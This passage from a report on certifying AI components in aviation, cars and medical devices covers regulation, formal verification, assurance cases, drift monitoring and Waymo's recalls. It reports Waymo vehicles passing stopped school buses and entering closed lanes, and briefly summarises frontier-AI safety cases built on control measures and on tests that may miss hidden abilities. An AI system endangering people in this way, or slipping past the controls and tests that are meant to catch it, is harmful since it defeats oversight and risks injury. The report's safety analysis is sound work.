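4. It checks independently that it used the data correctly, and then verifies the whole system against the original requirements.

A proof about the exported network supports the second step. It supports the third only if it also covers the program on the device, for example through the error margins described earlier.

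These documents are at different stages, and none of EASA's has become binding law yet.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2) |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses pending | General rules for Levels 1 and 2 |
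| EASA's second proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | Rules for individual aviation domains |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft of 3 June 2026 | Adds advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | Development of machine learning for aircraft and air traffic systems |

EASA can already apply Issue 2 to a single project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant will show compliance. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the new rules, is also based on Issue 2. Unmanned Airspace reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described it as a future step. An unmanned aircraft that acts on its network's output without real-time human intervention would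 be Level 3, which only the draft Issue 3 addresses for now.

Both authorities might eventually accept the joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, with about 1,800 comments from the first American ballot still to work through. At the end of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft. The supporting material and worked use cases are targeted for June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

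The standard's first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, and only up to level C. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also intends at first to accept no learned components at level A or B. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so the ACAS Xu networks would probably fall into one of those two levels. If so, they would have no standard route to approval, even with a flawless proof.

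The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), works case by case. Its first example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A poor recommendation does little harm and the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an "issue paper" on how such evidence could show compliance. The FAA didn't relax the requirements, even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

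Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about ED-324's emphasis on how developers work, and would rather evaluate the finished network. The FAA has named six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements:

- how closely the outputs match the data
- how the network behaves inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
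- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

A verifier can help directly with sensitivity and with behaviour inside the ODD. The expected error and the confidence need statistics on representative data.

The FAA's unease seems justified. In their 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The ACAS Xu networks performed as well as their lookup table in simulation, but a search found collisions that their designers would not have accepted.

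### What formal verification counts for

No authority described here requires a formal proof or promises to accept one. An applicant may therefore offer a proof as evidence, but has to negotiate its acceptance. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA is exploring formal methods as a means of compliance, along with run-time monitors and automatic generation of test data. Formal methods are also being considered for ED-324, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announces a video episode on their use in the draft.

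Aviation has a precedent in DO-333, a supplement that since 2011 has let developers of ordinary avionics software replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, provided that the method is sound. It wasn't written for neural networks, but applying the same condition to them would exclude the sampling tools described earlier unless a sound verifier confirmed their results.

The verifier itself also needs scrutiny. EASA (2026) argues that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. It makes sense to apply this reasoning to verifiers. The team shouldn't rely on an "unsat" result alone, given the errors that the competitions have exposed. A proof certificate is attractive because the team would have to qualify only the small program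 that checks it.

### Mapping proofs to objectives: a remaining-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried this use of proofs in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023). The network they studied estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings of its condition. Maintenance staff can use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace the part.

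One objective is stability, meaning a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. For the two-input network on the unit square, a verifier can prove that y changes by at most 0.02 when each input changes by at most 0.01. For the estimator, stability limits how many hours the estimate may shift when noise disturbs the readings.

Another useful requirement is monotonicity. If a reading that indicates damage rises and the others stay the same, the estimated life should not rise. Testing this requires comparing two runs, so an engineer gives the verifier two copies of the network. The damage reading in the second copy must be at least as high as in the first, with the other readings equal, and the verifier checks whether the second estimate can be higher. The two-input network fails this kind of test because y can either fall or rise as x₁ increases. With x₂ at 0.5,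 raising x₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers y from 0.3 to 0.2, but raising x₁ from 0.7 to 0.8 increases y from 0.2 to 0.3.

The table shows how such properties relate to what EASA asks for.

| EASA's objective | What a verifier can contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stable outputs | A limit on how far the estimate moves when the readings change slightly | Readings outside the neighbourhoods the team checked |
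| Behaviour that meets the requirements | A proof that more damage never gives a longer estimate | Whether the estimate is accurate |
| Unchanged behaviour on the target hardware | The same properties with a margin for rounding | Compiler and hardware faults |
| A numerical limit on the error for new data | Nothing by itself | The error on real bearings |

The second row is important because a network that outputs "500 hours" for every bearing is perfectly stable and never breaks the monotonicity rule, but would be useless for maintenance. An applicant needs the proofs to rule out erratic behaviour and the test data to show accuracy.

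The first row has a gap too. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA wants evidence of stability across the entire ODD, while a typical stability property covers only inputs near one recorded input. Even a thousand such proofs would leave out the readings between the recordings. With dozens of input values, the team can't cover those readings by dividing the domain into boxes, as it could for ACAS Xu.

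This estimator is nevertheless a much better candidate for approval than a collision-avoidance network. A bearing wears out over many flights, so an inspector has time to look at it, and the inspection doesn't depend on the network. If the team sets a fixed maximum interval between inspections, a long estimate can't postpone an inspection indefinitely. The team can enforce that limit, so it could then deploy the network in an advisory role.

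### Cars, the EU AI Act and frontier AI

Road vehicle standards rely on assurance arguments even more explicitly. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera network may work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian behind a reflection. Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known dangerous scenarios, and argue that few unknown ones remain. The last step is the hardest, and a proof about known input ranges can't show that few unknown scenarios remain.

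ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this and the older rules on equipment faults to AI components in vehicles. It calls for safety requirements on the component, suitable data and an assurance argument. UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products, makes a safety case the central document and lists many topics that the case must address. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. That flexibility helps developers of unusual systems, but two companies can follow the standard and accept quite different risks. None of these standards requires formal verification of a network.

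The EU AI Act requires risk management, data governance, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems. It doesn't require a proof either. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new starting dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as parts of critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in regulated products. The Act applies to aircraft and cars through the laws of each sector, which is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

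The same amendments took machinery out of the directly applicable regime. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee. A team that makes such a brake should still prepare an assurance case, because the hazard is the same whether or not the law requires safeguards.

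Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have to argue that a model is safe without a proof that covers all of it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument they could use. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that it can be trusted despite its abilities. If AI advisers become reliable enough, the developer could also defer to their judgment. The evidence for an inability argument comes from tests in which people try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, just as failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a property holds. The argument also stops being valid when the model improves.

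### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. They had left 40% of the hazards open. An independent adviser had also looked at the case, so outside review doesn't solve the problem by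 itself.

Formal verification partly protects a deployment decision from wishful thinking. If a property is false, a complete verifier will return a counterexample, whatever result the engineer hopes for. Bak and Tran wanted a safety proof but found collisions. People still choose the property, though, and decide what to do when it fails. A team can label each counterexample "acceptable", as happened with property 2, or pick a speed range in which the proof works without checking whether aircraft fly at those speeds.

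Supporters of assurance cases respond by making rebuttals a required part of the document. A separate group can try to refute the case and earn credit for each claim it defeats. In the worked table, this group would start with the second row and simulate intruders that turn. The case shouldn't go forward until its authors have answered each rebuttal with new evidence, a tighter condition or a weaker claim. It also helps to set the properties, the test data and the acceptable failure rate before anyone sees the results, since people who choose the acceptable rate afterwards tend to set it just above the measured one.

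Another reply is that the alternatives have the same weakness. An engineer filling in a checklist can also look only for evidence that each item is satisfied, and a checklist written for conventional software may not mention the operating distribution. An assurance case at least puts the assumption "intruders fly straight" in writing, so a pilot who has never worked with neural networks can reject it.

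Leveson's objection is still a good reason not to let a team approve its own case. It is a weaker reason to abandon the format, because the search for hazards she proposes can supply the rebuttals. The reviewer should ask to see the claims the team gave up along the way. If there are none, either the system was unusually simple or nobody tried very hard to refute the case.

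## Reopening the decision after release

An approval covers one program on one device, used under stated conditions. When the team later retrains the network, replaces a camera or starts using the system in another city, it has to work out which evidence still applies. Repeating every check is the safe option, but a team that faces months of work for each small change may put off changes that fix faults.

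| Event | Evidence that no longer counts | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Verdicts, test results, error bounds, and monitors that use the network's internal values | All of them, with the failure-free trials counted from zero |
| New compiler, chip or number format | The comparison between the device and the verified function | The device comparison; the verifier only if the new error exceeds the margin |
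| New sensor | Assumptions about noise and delay, and tests made with the old sensor | Sensor error, input ranges, closed-loop analysis, monitor thresholds, field tests |
| New site | The operating distribution and the failure rate | Traffic recordings, the risk calculation, the assumptions about the surroundings |
| Different users or traffic | The frequency of each kind of input, and assumptions about how people react | The risk calculation; the closed-loop analysis if people react differently |
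| Newly found hazard | The claim that the properties cover every hazard | A new property on the unchanged network, and a search of old records for the hazard |

A new site changes how often inputs occur but leaves the proofs about the network intact. New weights are the expensive case.

### Reusing an earlier proof

After a network is retrained, a verifier can sometimes reuse part of the work behind an old proof. Computer scientists call this *incremental verification*. Suppose retraining changes the first hidden unit of the network y = |x₁ − x₂| from ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to ReLU(1.02x₁ − x₂). The output must not exceed 1.1 on the unit square, and the team has a proof that the old output never exceeded 1.

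The method that takes the least computation reuses that bound. The sum entering the unit rises by 0.02x₁, which is at most 0.02, and a ReLU never enlarges a change. The new output is therefore at most 1.02, which shows that the property still holds without running the verifier again.

A verifier can also reuse its splits. A tool with plain interval bounds had to divide the old problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁. It can start the new run from those two cases and prove y ≤ 1.02 in each. In a large network, this avoids repeating the search for useful splits. An outdated split may slow the tool down but can't produce a wrong "holds", because the tool computes fresh bounds for every case. Reusing old bounds on hidden units, however, can make a verifier unsound. For example, when x₂ ≥ x₁, the old h₁ was always 0, but the new one can reach 0.02.

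Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured the savings from a related shortcut. In the experiment, a network with 240 parameters steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Let m be the safety margin of the old network and L the most that the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. Any new parameters within a distance of

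r = m/L

from the old ones are then safe too. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, r is 0.0073. Checking this distance took about 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the robot again took 410. All 500 updates in the test passed, but Scrivens had chosen their size so that they would stay within the radius.

The savings apply to very small changes. Scrivens judged safety by simulation and estimated L from random changes to the parameters, so the 240-parameter result isn't a proof. With a provable value of L, the radius was 0.009 for 84 parameters and only 0.00003 for 17,408. The smaller radius lets each of the 17,408 parameters move by about 0.0000002 if all of them change equally, which is barely more than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1. Ordinary retraining changes parameters far more than that. On a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the shortcut avoided 7,550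 of 10,000 prompt evaluations during 200 steps of fine-tuning, but Scrivens had only an estimate of L for that model.

Reuse also stops working when updates add up. In the two-input example, each retraining of the same size can use up another 0.02 of the margin, so after five the bound reaches 1.1 and the sixth needs a new proof, even if the outputs have barely moved. If the team adds a layer or retrains from a fresh random start, the old and new units no longer correspond, and the old splits are useless. For networks as quick to verify as those in ACAS Xu, reuse is hardly worth the extra code to trust.

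### How long a change takes to show

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, such as traffic becoming denser, a lens getting scratched, or schools reopening after the summer. Engineers call such a change in the inputs, or in the right response to them, *drift*. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes monitoring for drift by comparing the inputs and outputs in service with a baseline from training. A monitor that checks inputs one at a time can miss drift, because every input may look ordinary while the mix changes.

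A team can quickly detect a shift among common inputs. Suppose unusual encounters made up 5% of the traffic in the tests and now make up 10%. About 170 independent encounters are enough to detect this change with 84% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The team can then recalculate the estimated failure rate with the new shares. But it will only notice shifts in quantities it records.

Failures take much longer to count. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that Waymo's taxis were driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). At Waymo's published rates, that distance produces 1.3 crashes a week with a reported injury and 0.02 with a serious injury or death. Suppose the team wants to know whether a software release has doubled these rates. For each type of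 crash, it waits until it would expect ten at the old rate and raises an alarm if it counts 16 or more. This test has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting a doubled rate. The table gives the waiting times for detecting a doubling and two other increases, with similar error rates.

| Crashes counted | Rate up by 20% | Rate doubled | Rate up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 2.7 years | 7.5 weeks | 3 days |
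| With a serious injury or death | 180 years | 9.6 years | 25 weeks |

These times are optimistic because they assume independent crashes and a single check at the end of the period. A team that checks every week needs a higher threshold and has to wait longer. The count also restarts with each release that changes how the car drives. A larger fleet shortens the wait but exposes more people to the fault in the meantime.

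A team therefore has to count more frequent, less serious events, such as traffic violations, hard braking and calls for remote help. The next case would not have appeared in crash statistics, because no crash occurred.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for such a bus and then driven on.

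Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the path. Waymo does not attribute the fault to a neural network, so the case is evidence about a whole system that includes learned parts.

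Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, but it drove all of them with software older than the August release. The recall report describes no tests of that release with stopped buses. The feature that caused the trouble was old, but its input changed when the prediction method did, and the earlier evidence about the feature did not cover its use with the new method. A team that retests only the component it modified will miss this kind of fault before release.

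Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then went on. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out, so counting violations led them to the fault within weeks of the release.

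On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for a bus over waiting for it. Waymo reports that validation was successful but doesn't describe the tests. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last from 14 November.

Waymo's robotaxis kept improperly passing school buses after the fix. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Those five alone are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars received it as late as 17 November. But in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported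 at least four more violations since the update.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce its recommendations, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but a software fix that only keeps the car from putting the bus's progress first can't prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer that the car acts on.

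Waymo argues that it handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week and does better than human drivers. That may be true, but comparing the two requires violations per encounter for both. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate Waymo's rate. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met with the district in December to discuss the collection of data on buses' light patterns. Such data would have been more useful before the August release.

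In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

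Those two statements can both be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and there have been roughly 35 weeks of school since. If, for example, 20 incidents had come before the fix and 21 after, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because NHTSA kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

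Waymo's own figure allows a rough check. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If Waymo received no citations during the roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November, the rule of three gives a rate of at most 0.15 a week, a fall of over 90%. This supports Waymo if its count is complete and officials still issue citations as readily as before. But it is stronger evidence for the later improvements than for the November fix, because the citations apparently continued until March. Nobody has shown that the November fix worked by itself, and NHTSA's inquiry is still open.

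The team could also have restricted the domain. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when district buses run, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused. Pausing during those hours would have meant losing a few hours of service on school days, but it would have prevented the 12 January incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m.

Waymo did restrict its service after a different failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads in conditions with a raised risk of flooding, as it reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Restricting the service first is better because a restriction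 can take effect before anyone knows how to repair the software.

Lifting a restriction needs as much evidence as the original approval. Waymo limited freeway driving in April 2026 after six cars had passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones. It lifted the limits after improving how the cars respond to ramp closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area failed at a different kind of closure, driving between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The eleven construction-zone incidents that led to California's freeway ban followed that autumn.

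### Duties after approval

US federal law doesn't require anyone to approve a car's driving software before release, so the main powers of the regulator, NHTSA, apply afterwards. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report and remedy it. It must also answer NHTSA's questions or face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan after release, collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident means actual harm, such as an injury or major damage to property, or a breach of fundamental rights. A fault like the one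 with the school buses would probably not trigger these deadlines if nobody was hurt, so the monitoring plan should set its own limits for near misses.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and that the first assessment covered.

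The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea further for medical devices. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Any other significant change needs a new submission.

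A plan like this would also suit the bearing estimator from the previous section. Its developers could commit to retraining once a year on newly worn bearings, keeping the same inputs and use. They would release each new network only if every stability and monotonicity property still held and the error on a fixed set of bearings stayed below a stated number of hours. Otherwise the old network would stay in service. The plan would not cover a new type of bearing or a new sensor, so the developers would have to reopen the original decision for either one.

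Aviation has less guidance on this so far. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the period after deployment is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. An operator of a collision-avoidance network would have to write its own rules for when to restrict the aircraft, who can order a restriction, and what evidence is needed to lift it, and should do so before the first flight.
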